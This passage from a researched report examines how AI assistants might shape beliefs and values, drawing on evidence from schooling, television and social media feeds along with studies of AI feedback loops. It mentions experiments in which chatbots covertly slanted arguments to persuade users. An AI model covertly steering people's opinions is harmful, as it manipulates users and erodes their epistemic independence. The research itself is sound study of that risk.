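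Their mathematical model has one AI and many users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence, and users talk only to the AI. The result depends on this condition:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives to the AI's. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product of these three is below 1. If it is above 1, the repeated counting outweighs the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

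The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the weight the AI gives each user should shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Models also learn from sources other than their users, and people check facts and talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know how these influences interact with the loop.

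Their simulations used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano in place of people. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the result as an expert view. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert. On all four topics, the group's opinions gathered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can occur among language models that follow instructions and receive no outside evidence, but not that people would behave the same way.

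To study real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 public ChatGPT conversations over a year that also supplied most of Zu's data. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how varied these were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when ChatGPT switched to a new version of a model. A gradual change in who uses it should not alter the trend suddenly on those dates. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for differences between them. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

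Even a clear result would leave most of the loop untested. The concepts people type show what they use a chatbot for, which may have little to do with what they believe. For example, users might raise fewer moral subjects because a new version is better at programming. The data also can't show that the new versions had learned opinions from earlier users, the step that would make the process a loop. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

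## What compulsory schooling does to beliefs and values

Schools were teaching whole generations the same material long before AI assistants existed. They can change what pupils believe, sometimes for decades, but particular lessons mostly have modest effects, and governments don't always get the effects they want. In one of the best-measured cases, new politics textbooks in China moved students' views on government, democracy and markets by roughly 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, but did not clearly change their sense of identity.

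Research on schooling covers three effects. Some studies compare people who spent more years in school with people who spent fewer. Others compare pupils with equal years of schooling who learned different material. A third group compares people who grew up under different political systems, where school was one influence among many. Changing an assistant's slant is most like changing pupils' textbooks, because users would have had an assistant either way.

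### More years in school

People who stay in school longer tend to have richer parents and different interests, so comparing them with people who left early doesn't isolate the effect of schooling. Researchers instead use laws that raised the school-leaving age. If everyone born after a certain date has to stay an extra year, people born just before and just after that date should differ mainly in their schooling.

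The economist Daniel Hungerman used Canadian laws in this way in 2014 and found that an extra year of school made people about 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. Naci Mocan and Luiza Pogorelova studied reforms in 11 European countries and found that additional schooling made people less religious and less likely to pray or believe in lucky charms. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall found that reforms in five Western European countries reduced opposition to immigration. The findings came from surveys of adults, often decades after they had left school.

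An extra year of school can also change opinions indirectly, by affecting the rest of a person's life. In a separate study, Marshall found that people whom a 1947 British reform kept in school longer were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative for each additional year. His explanation is that they earned more and so came to prefer lower taxes and less redistribution.

Some studies have found no effect or mixed effects. Thomas Siedler studied West German states that added a compulsory year of schooling after the Second World War. More educated people there were more interested in politics and more supportive of democracy, but Siedler found no evidence that the extra schooling was the cause. In Kenya, Willa Friedman and colleagues studied a randomised scholarship programme that raised girls' test scores and kept more of them in secondary school. The young women became less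 willing to accept domestic violence or political authority and more likely to see political violence as legitimate, but they were no more likely to vote.

None of these studies can show which lessons mattered, or whether lessons mattered at all. To find out, researchers need to compare pupils who spend the same time in school but read different books.

### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China gradually replaced its high-school politics textbooks. The government wanted the new ones to change pupils' opinions, and one textbook author wrote that they would "influence an entire generation of young people". In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the old and new books and surveyed 1,954 Peking University undergraduates in 2013. Of these, 619 had studied the old curriculum and 1,335 the new one.

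The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and mentions of "democracy" rose from 11 to 282. The new books presented democracy as orderly participation under Communist Party leadership. They mentioned the "market economy" less often (67 times, down from 208) and described unregulated markets as a cause of waste, instability and inequality. They also added passages on the rule of law, the unity of China's ethnic groups and protecting the environment.

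Each province switched to the new textbooks in a particular year, and only for pupils who were just starting high school. Pupils a year ahead kept the old books for all three years and took a college entrance exam on the old material. These two year groups in the same province therefore grew up in nearly the same conditions but read different books.

Suppose the last class with the old books gives local government an average trust rating of 3.1 out of 5, and the first class with the new books gives it 3.4. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because younger students may be more trusting. So the researchers also look at a province where both classes used the same books. If trust rose there from 3.0 to 3.1, the estimated effect of the new books is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. This method is called difference in differences. Cantoni and colleagues applied it to 29 provinces at once with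 the equation:

y = γ(class) + δ(province) + β × new curriculum + ε

Here y is a student's answer and β is the effect of the new books. "New curriculum" is 1 for students who had them and 0 for the others. The term γ allows for nationwide differences between entry years, δ allows for lasting differences between provinces, and ε is individual variation.

The estimate would be wrong if something else changed for exactly the same classes in the same provinces. Richer provinces tended to switch first, but allowing for provincial income, school spending or changes of provincial leader made little difference to most of the results. Attitudes also hardly drifted in the years before a province switched.

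### Which views changed

The table gives the main results. A positive number means that students moved in the direction the government wanted.

| Outcome | Effect, in SD | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Yes |
| Seeing officials as public-spirited and bribery as uncommon | 0.16 | Yes |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
| Doubting ordinary people's political judgment | 0.16 | Borderline |
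| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Seeing ethnic minorities as fellow Chinese | 0.06 | No |
| Feeling Chinese more than a world citizen | 0.07 | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | Yes |
| Political activity | 0.08 | No |

The books increased students' trust in government, but their trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and people in general did not change.

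The results on identity are surprising given how much space the new books gave it. References to the "homeland" rose from 1 to 51 and to the "Chinese ethnic group" from 1 to 100, a larger proportional increase than for elections or democracy. National and ethnic identity are more like lasting commitments than opinions of the local courts are, and pupils had probably heard about them at home and elsewhere for years before high school. Repeating a message more often may have little effect on people who already have a settled view.

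The new books covered environmental protection much less, mentioning the term four times. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may also have seen it as a threat to economic growth, another government priority. That would explain why support for it fell, although the fall could be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker in one respect than it appears in the table. The researchers treated each combination of province and entry year as a separate group. When they allowed for similarities among all students from the same province, the p-value for trust rose from 0.006 to 0.062, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the books had no effect.) The p-value for markets rose from 0.034 to 0.074, while the one for Chinese democracy stayed below 0.05. The democracy result became unclear in a different check, which allowed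 each province to have its own trend. The general pattern is convincing, but no single number in the table is very precise.

### Persuasion rates for the textbooks

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which leave out people who would have held the view anyway. When asked about markets, for example, about 70 percent of the students declined to say that a market economy is always preferable. The researchers estimated that the new books raised that share by 8.7 percentage points among those who read them. Without the books, the share would have been about 64 percent, leaving 36 percent to persuade. Dividing 8.7 by 36 gives a persuasion rate of 24 percent.

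The rate was 47 percent for trust in local government, 38 percent for trust in the central government and 18 percent for seeing China as democratic. It was only 8 percent for national identity and 1 percent for planning to vote in local elections. The median across all questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter had rates above 20 percent.

The highest persuasion rates call for some caution. The rate for not buying bonds was almost 50 percent, but the change was 2.6 percentage points and could have been chance. The rate is so high because it is calculated only among the roughly 5 percent of students who would otherwise have owned bonds. For questions answered on a scale, the researchers also had to choose a cutoff for who counted as persuaded, and they used the median answer.

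The rates also don't account for how much more attention a three-year course takes than a television broadcast. They measure the course's effect relative to an older official course rather than to no course, so the total effect of political education in China could be much larger than the difference between the two courses.

### Whether students meant their answers

Some evidence suggests that the students were not just repeating what they had learned to say in a one-party state. The survey was confidential and asked for opinions, mostly using questions from existing social surveys that did not resemble exam questions. The answers also varied widely. About 65 percent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5, and more students rated their trust in the police at 2 than at 5. The effect was no different among more cautious students, who had the most reason to hide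 their views.

This makes it unlikely that students were only repeating memorised answers, but the new books may have changed which opinions they felt comfortable expressing. The change in investment is some evidence of a real shift in their views, though the students reported their own investments.

The new books may have had some of their effect by teaching facts. Students who had them were about 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, which is a reason to see China as more democratic. In terms of Fishbein's formula, the books may have changed what students believed about their government without changing what they wanted from a government, but nobody gave the students a questionnaire about values such as security or independence.

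Only 18.6 percent of Peking University's undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later got paper questionnaires from 347 students who had ignored it, and the effect went in the same direction as in the original survey in 8 of 12 areas. Doubt about ordinary people's judgment moved the other way, but the estimates were imprecise because there were so few students. Peking University students are also unusually good at learning textbooks, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, and they have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which could make it smaller.

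### Other changes to the curriculum

Curriculum changes in other countries have also affected pupils' beliefs about the subject taught more than their wider outlook. Benjamin Arold studied American states that expanded or reduced the teaching of evolution. Pupils who learned more about it were more likely to believe in evolution as adults and to work in the life sciences, but they were no less religious and their politics did not change.

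In another study, Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow looked at West German states that stopped making religious education compulsory. As adults, the affected pupils were less religious, prayed less and went to church less often. They also held more egalitarian views of men's and women's roles. But the researchers found no effect on their ethical and political values, even though many people defend religious education as a way to teach such values.

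Ordinary civics lessons may have very little effect. When Kenneth Langton and M. Kent Jennings surveyed American high-school seniors in the 1960s, those who had taken civics hardly differed in political knowledge, interest or tolerance from those who had not. The courses made more difference for Black students. Langton and Jennings suggested that most pupils had already heard the material elsewhere. Their comparison was not an experiment, but the explanation fits the Chinese results on identity. It would apply to an assistant too, since an answer that repeats what a user has heard many times adds less than one on an unfamiliar subject.

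Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who spent more of their schooling under Catalonia's bilingual system, introduced in 1983, felt more Catalan, including those whose parents came from elsewhere in Spain. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the reform changed both the language and the content of lessons during a period of wide political change, so it is hard to tell which of these made people feel more Catalan.

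### Growing up under a political system

Much larger differences appear between people who lived under different regimes. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans in surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were considerably more likely to think that the state should support the unemployed, the sick and the old. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The difference was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated it would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

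Schools alone don't explain this difference. East Germans also had state employers, state media and state childcare, and after reunification they were poorer than West Germans, which gave them a practical reason to support redistribution. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann have since shown that the two regions already differed before the Second World War, for example in church attendance and the size of the working class. About a fifth of East Germany's population left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed systematically from those who stayed.

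Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the whole population to hold extreme antisemitic views. Besides attending Nazi schools, they had been exposed to the Hitler Youth and years of radio and film. The effect was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so indoctrination seems to have worked best where people at home already agreed with it.

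### When schooling backfires

Compulsion can also provoke resistance. After the First World War, several American states banned the teaching of German in schools to make the children of German immigrants more American. Vasiliki Fouka compared children affected by the bans with those who were too old or lived in other states. As adults, the affected children were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their own children German names.

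One possible explanation is that parents made up for the ban by teaching their heritage more actively at home. The ban was also easy to see and plainly hostile, whereas the Chinese textbooks mostly praised institutions that pupils already lived with, which gave families less to resist. If the same is true of assistants, a slant that users recognise as an attack on their identity would be more likely to backfire than one they barely notice. The reaction to covert persuasion was much milder in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but the topic was basic income, which is not part of many people's identity.

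### What may give schooling its force

Compulsory schooling reaches more of its intended audience than persuasive chatbots have, because pupils are taught a subject whether or not they bring it up. About 94 percent of the Peking University students identified the cover of the textbook their province should have given them, years after using it. In the covert chatbot experiment, only about half of the people assigned to the hidden argument heard it because of their assignment.

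Children also spend far more hours in school than most people spend with an assistant, although only a small part of that time goes to politics. Exams make pupils pay attention to that part. The Chinese results allow a rough check of whether exam pressure matters, because humanities students were tested on the politics material in the main college entrance exam, while science students were tested on it in a less important exam.

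| Effect of the new textbooks | Humanities students | Science students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.45 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.51 SD | 0.21 SD |

The effects were larger where more depended on the exam, but the differences are within the margin of error. Humanities students also spent more time on politics and had chosen to specialise in similar subjects. Science students changed their views too, so the exam can't be the whole explanation.

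Classmates may influence pupils' beliefs as much as books do. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington, a liberal women's college in Vermont. Most came from conservative families, but many became more liberal the longer they stayed, and those who took part most fully in college life tended to change most. In China, everyone in a class read the same textbook, so part of its measured effect may come from pupils talking to each other. The office worker's conversations with her assistant are private, though, and her friends' assistants may give them different answers.

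### Whether views formed in youth last

The idea that young people's views are especially easy to shape and then last combines two claims. The first has good support. In surveys that questioned the same Americans several times, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found that attitudes changed most in late adolescence and early adulthood and were much more stable after that. Values seem to follow a similar pattern. In the Dutch survey described earlier, millennials' rankings of their values changed more over 12 years than baby boomers' did.

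Whether beliefs formed in youth last depends on what happens afterwards. Researchers followed up the Bennington women in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and most were still more liberal than other women of their age and education. But many had married liberal husbands and made liberal friends, who gave them little reason to change back. The German survey results on antisemitism show that beliefs from childhood can last for 50 years, even after the state that taught them has gone. In contrast, East Germans who had grown up under communism gradually moved towards West German views. The gap between East and West Germans was largest among the oldest, which suggests that total years of exposure matter as well as exposure in youth.

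The textbook effects were still present when Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students about one to four years after they left high school, and they were not limited to the youngest students. In the AI experiments, 14 percent of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after five to ten months. The share of the textbook effect that remained is unknown, because nobody surveyed the Chinese students at the end of the course, when the effect might have been larger. The results are also hard to compare because a course repeats its message for months, whereas participants in the AI experiments had one conversation.

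The age at which someone starts using an assistant could therefore matter. A 15-year-old who asks an assistant about politics has fewer settled opinions than her mother, and may spend the next ten years choosing friends, a job and a newspaper that fit the opinions she forms. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion have used adults.

### School systems that give pupils an assistant

Several governments are now bringing assistants into schools. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* lists Estonia and Greece among the first members of the company's programme for national education systems. Estonia's programme, AI Leap, is the best documented. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the programme's first year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. Teachers got accounts in August 2025, and pupils got an app in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law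 to allow it.

The app is a version of ChatGPT designed to avoid giving pupils the answers. If a pupil asks for an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for. The developers test it against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to explain their reasoning. The criteria cover how it teaches but not its political or moral leanings.

By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. In May, the education minister said about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using it, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). The programme expanded to vocational and basic schools in September, but basic-school pupils don't have the app yet (Õpetajate Leht, *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026). For now, the work there focuses on training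 teachers.

Pupils have been lukewarm. A Korean summary of an OpenAI report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), gives an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) reports that some pupils think the app asks too many questions and prefer one that answers straight away. This limits how much a government can influence pupils through an official assistant, because they can switch to a competitor's app, whereas they have to use the official textbook to pass the exam.

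The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial uses tests and chat records to study learning, motivation, persistence and self-regulation. The listed outcomes do not include beliefs or values. Apolitical reported that results were due later in 2026.

They do appear in a risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the university's Centre for Ethics. One of its 12 risks is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with Estonia's. The assessment describes this as a scenario to guard against and does not measure it. Another risk is that pupils might withdraw from other people. When the programme held discussions with 950 pupils in spring 2026, their most common point was that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru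 kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

El Salvador's plan is larger and more politically charged. In December 2025, its government and xAI announced that they would bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Grok's answers had changed overnight earlier that year after Elon Musk objected to one of them. China's government began planning its curriculum reform in 1999, but it had to write new textbooks and train teachers, and the reform did not reach the last provinces until 2010. A company, by contrast, can change an assistant's instructions for every school at once, and parents can't find the changes by comparing printed textbooks from one year to the next.

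Introducing assistants gradually would at least make their effects easier to study. If schools receive an assistant in different years, researchers can survey neighbouring classes with and without it, as they did with the Chinese textbooks. Estonia gave its upper secondary schools access at the same time, so the randomised trial is the better opportunity there. Adding a questionnaire about attitudes and values to the trial would cost little.

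## What news, television and social media do to beliefs and values

The effects of media are harder to measure than those of a school curriculum because television viewers and social media users choose what they look at, while pupils have to read the official textbook. Studies that overcome this problem find that news and social media change votes and opinions, mostly by small amounts and often only while the exposure continues. The best evidence of a slower change in how people live comes from entertainment. In Brazil, women had fewer children after soap operas about small families reached their area.

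### People choose media that suit them

In 2000, 37.5 percent of Americans who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 percent of everyone else (DellaVigna and Kaplan, *The Fox News Effect*, 2007). The conservative channel may have turned some viewers into Republicans, or Republicans may have been more likely to watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a similar pattern among CNN viewers, so Republicans may have watched more cable news in general.

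Early research could not separate these explanations. In the 1940s and 1950s, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, most voters became surer of what they already thought, and very few changed sides. For decades after, many researchers believed that mass communication had "minimal effects".

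Viewers still strongly tend to choose television that matches their politics. *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) found that about 1 in 7 Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few of those who share their channel's politics also watch the other side's channels.

To measure persuasion, researchers need something that changes what people watch for reasons unrelated to their politics. Some use a channel's position in the cable lineup or the dates when it reached different towns, and others pay people to switch channels.

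### Fox News and the cable lineup

Fox News launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, depending partly on when they signed a contract and how many channels they could carry. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered the channel in 32.5 percent of its towns and Adelphia in 7.5 percent. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had it.

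The towns that got Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed, which makes it more likely that Fox caused the difference. The Republican share of the Senate vote also rose by about 0.7 points, although Fox covered few of those races, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, where Fox had more competition.

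The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. In one sample, 16.6 percent of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5 percent recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. If the first group counts as viewers, Fox persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If only the second group counts, the rate rises to 11 to 28 percent, because the same number of votes comes from far fewer people.

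*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) later found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. Better records reduce the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Their own method also works for later years, when nearly every cable system carried Fox. People flicking through channels spend more time on those near the start of the lineup, so they watch Fox more if it is channel 25 than if it is channel 65. Fox's position depended largely on when a cable company had negotiated with each new channel and upgraded its equipment, and was unrelated to how the area had voted in 1996. As expected, it didn't predict how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox, since they had a different lineup.

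A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week and raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the viewers it affected. The corresponding estimate for the liberal channel MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

The 2.5 minutes a week is an average, and some people may have watched enough extra television to change their vote. If 1 person in 24 watched an extra hour a week and nobody else changed their habits, the average increase would be 2.5 minutes. An average shift of 0.3 points would then mean a shift of about 7 points among the people who watched more.

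Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which viewers' opinions move towards a channel's slant, and this shift makes them want to watch more of it. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008, after its audience had grown and its coverage had moved further right. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate. The model also suggests that Fox would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant, so competition for viewers did not keep it near the centre.

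Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, used channel positions to extend the evidence to 2020. They found little effect in 2000 and 2004. By 2012, a typical difference in position gave the Republican candidate about 0.5 points, and in 2016 and 2020 about 0.6. The same difference raised the share of people calling themselves Republicans by about 0.75 points, but moved people's policy views to the right by only about 0.01 SD. The policy estimates are noisy, and they are averages that include people who never watch Fox. Still, the channel's effect on votes and party labels is much clearer than its effect on policy views.

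News can also persuade through facts that have little to do with its slant. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which researchers gave some Virginia households subscriptions to the liberal *Washington Post* and others subscriptions to the conservative *Washington Times* a month before the 2005 election for governor. The *Post* increased the Democratic vote, with a persuasion rate of about 20 percent. The *Times* may have increased it too, though that result could be due to chance. One possible reason is that both papers reported information that made the Democrat look better than readers had expected.

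### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid Fox viewers to watch CNN during September 2020 to study what viewers came to believe, which election results don't show. They explain in an interview with Picot (*Priority Theme Spotlight*) that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC. They then randomly split the people who were willing to switch for money into two groups. One group earned $15 an hour for watching CNN, provided they passed quizzes about the programmes, and the other was not paid to switch.

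*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a study of 763 people. Most were strongly conservative, and they had been watching an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. The paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

Their beliefs about current events changed most. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they were 13 points less likely than the unpaid group to agree that many more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that their support for voting by mail was 7 points higher. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by about 3 points, but they were no less likely to vote for him. Their attitudes to race, climate change and policing hardly changed.

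Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what each channel leaves out. Fox said little about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere. CNN said little about Trump's role in getting Israel to establish normal relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A viewer of either channel could learn mostly true things and still get a distorted picture, like the office worker whose summary of the housing law didn't mention the park. After a month of watching CNN, participants were more likely to think that Fox would hide Trump's mistakes (by 0.20 SD), but they didn't think any better of CNN.

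Two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had gone back too. But Kalla called the later data inconclusive in Yale Alumni Magazine. If the effects did disappear, participants may have forgotten what they had learned from CNN, or Fox may have persuaded them again. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they have different implications for an assistant. If people forget, the assistant's influence will fade after they stop using it. If opinions return because a rival source persuades people again, the influence could last much longer in someone who has no other regular source.

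### Soap operas and cable television

Entertainment can reach people who avoid the news, and it shows ways of living rather than arguing for them. Tens of millions of people watch the soap operas that Globo, Brazil's main television network, has produced since the 1960s. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 of these shows and found that 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 percent had only one. In 1970, Brazilian women had nearly six children on average.

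Globo's television signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births across 3,475 areas as the signal spread. In a given year, a woman in an area with Globo was about 6 percent less likely to give birth, similar to the difference associated with two more years of education. The effect was largest among poorer and less educated women and among those aged 35 to 44. It was absent among women under 25, so the soap operas seem to have led women to have their last child earlier rather than their first child later.

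Fertility began to fall in an area only after Globo's signal reached it, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. The content of the programmes seems to have mattered. Parents who could receive Globo were more likely to name children after that year's soap opera characters. A rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births.

The effect explains only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate, which halved between 1970 and 1991. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so it doesn't show why women had fewer children. They may have come to value family less relative to other goals, or they may have wanted the same things as before and learned that a small family was a respectable way to get them.

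In *The Power of TV* (2009), Jensen and Oster surveyed the same people in rural India over three years as cable television spread. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that domestic violence was acceptable or to prefer sons to daughters. These attitudes are closer to values than an opinion of one politician is, because they affect how families treat their members for years. But only 21 of the 180 villages got cable during the study, and women may also have learned from television which answers sounded modern.

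A randomised experiment in Rwanda by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck helps to distinguish these possibilities. For a year, some communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation story changed listeners' sense of what other people considered normal, but did little to change their own beliefs. If the Brazilian and Indian programmes worked in the same way, people's behaviour could change well before their values do.

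### Social media feeds

Most social media platforms use an algorithm to decide which posts each person sees. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but after three months their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party had not detectably changed.

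Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the table, positive numbers for the political outcomes mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

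| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Objection to the criminal investigations of Trump | 0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Party identity and hostility to the other party | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on had four statistically significant effects, while switching it off had none. The algorithm seems to have influenced people partly by changing whom they followed. It showed users more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who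 had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps following those accounts, so its influence can continue.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The study covered only X during one summer, and the company can change its algorithm at any time.

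In a 2025 study of X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's feeds. Over ten days during the 2024 election campaign, this changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A feed can therefore change such feelings quickly, at least when researchers target the posts most likely to affect them.

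Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users' views on policy became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump slightly, although the result did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

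### Why a few weeks can't settle the effect of years

An experiment that takes a platform away measures how much of its past influence fades during the experiment, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose that years on a platform have shifted someone's opinions by 0.3 SD, and that each week without it removes 1 percent of the remaining shift. After seven weeks, 93 percent would remain. The change of 0.02 SD would be too small for the X experiment to detect, since its estimates for switching the algorithm off have a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SD. If each week removed 20 percent instead, the shift would shrink by about 0.24 SD, which the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Their result therefore counts against a large influence that fades quickly, but not against one that fades slowly.

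Experiments that add exposure for a few weeks may be too short for small effects to build up. *Dynamic Persuasion* reports that the effect of one partisan article or video clip can last up to a week. The study was less successful at measuring how such effects accumulate, which would take an experiment with much more statistical power.

Most of these experiments also change only the participants' media use, not that of the people around them. A participant who quits Facebook still talks to friends who use it and votes for politicians who campaign on it. The arrival of Fox News or Globo changed what a whole area could watch, so those studies include some of the influence that neighbours had on each other, and they cover years of exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Fox effect had not shrunk by 2004, and Ash and colleagues found that it grew until 2016. That growth doesn't prove that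 the effect built up within individuals, because Fox was also gaining viewers and moving to the right.

### Choice of source and heavy users

Two lessons from media research apply to studies of assistants. The first is that people's choice of source limits what can reach them. Most of the Fox viewers would not have watched CNN without payment, however persuasive it was. The second is that people don't always choose a source for its politics. Broockman and Kalla argue that viewers can form a habit of watching a partisan channel for its other qualities, and weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up over half of these channels' audiences. The office worker probably chose her assistant because it was good at letters and tax forms, or because it came with her phone. Its slant could therefore reach her even if she would never have picked a newspaper with the same views.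 Researchers could use phones' default assistants as Martin and Yurukoglu used channel positions, as long as the default was unrelated to the buyer's politics.

An average can also hide a large effect on heavy users. If an assistant moved one user in seven by 0.25 SD and nobody else, the average effect would be about 0.036 SD, almost the same as the covert chatbot's effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Comparing heavy users with light users would reintroduce self-selection. Researchers can instead record how much people use an assistant before an experiment begins, then compare heavy users who get one version with heavy users who get another. This takes a large sample. If one participant in seven is a heavy user, a study of 3,500 people has only 500 of them, and the margin of error for that group is about 2.6 times as wide as for the whole sample.

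## Whether reliance on assistants threatens epistemic independence

Epistemic independence is a person's ability to form, check and revise beliefs by their own judgment, including judgment about whom to trust. Most measured effects of assistants on political opinions are small or fade quickly, but relying on an assistant could still do lasting harm if it left people less able to notice and correct their own mistakes. Experiments show that people are poor at spotting a bad assistant when they aren't told the right answer. However, most people still get their news elsewhere, and assistants can correct false beliefs as well as spread them.

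### Trust in experts

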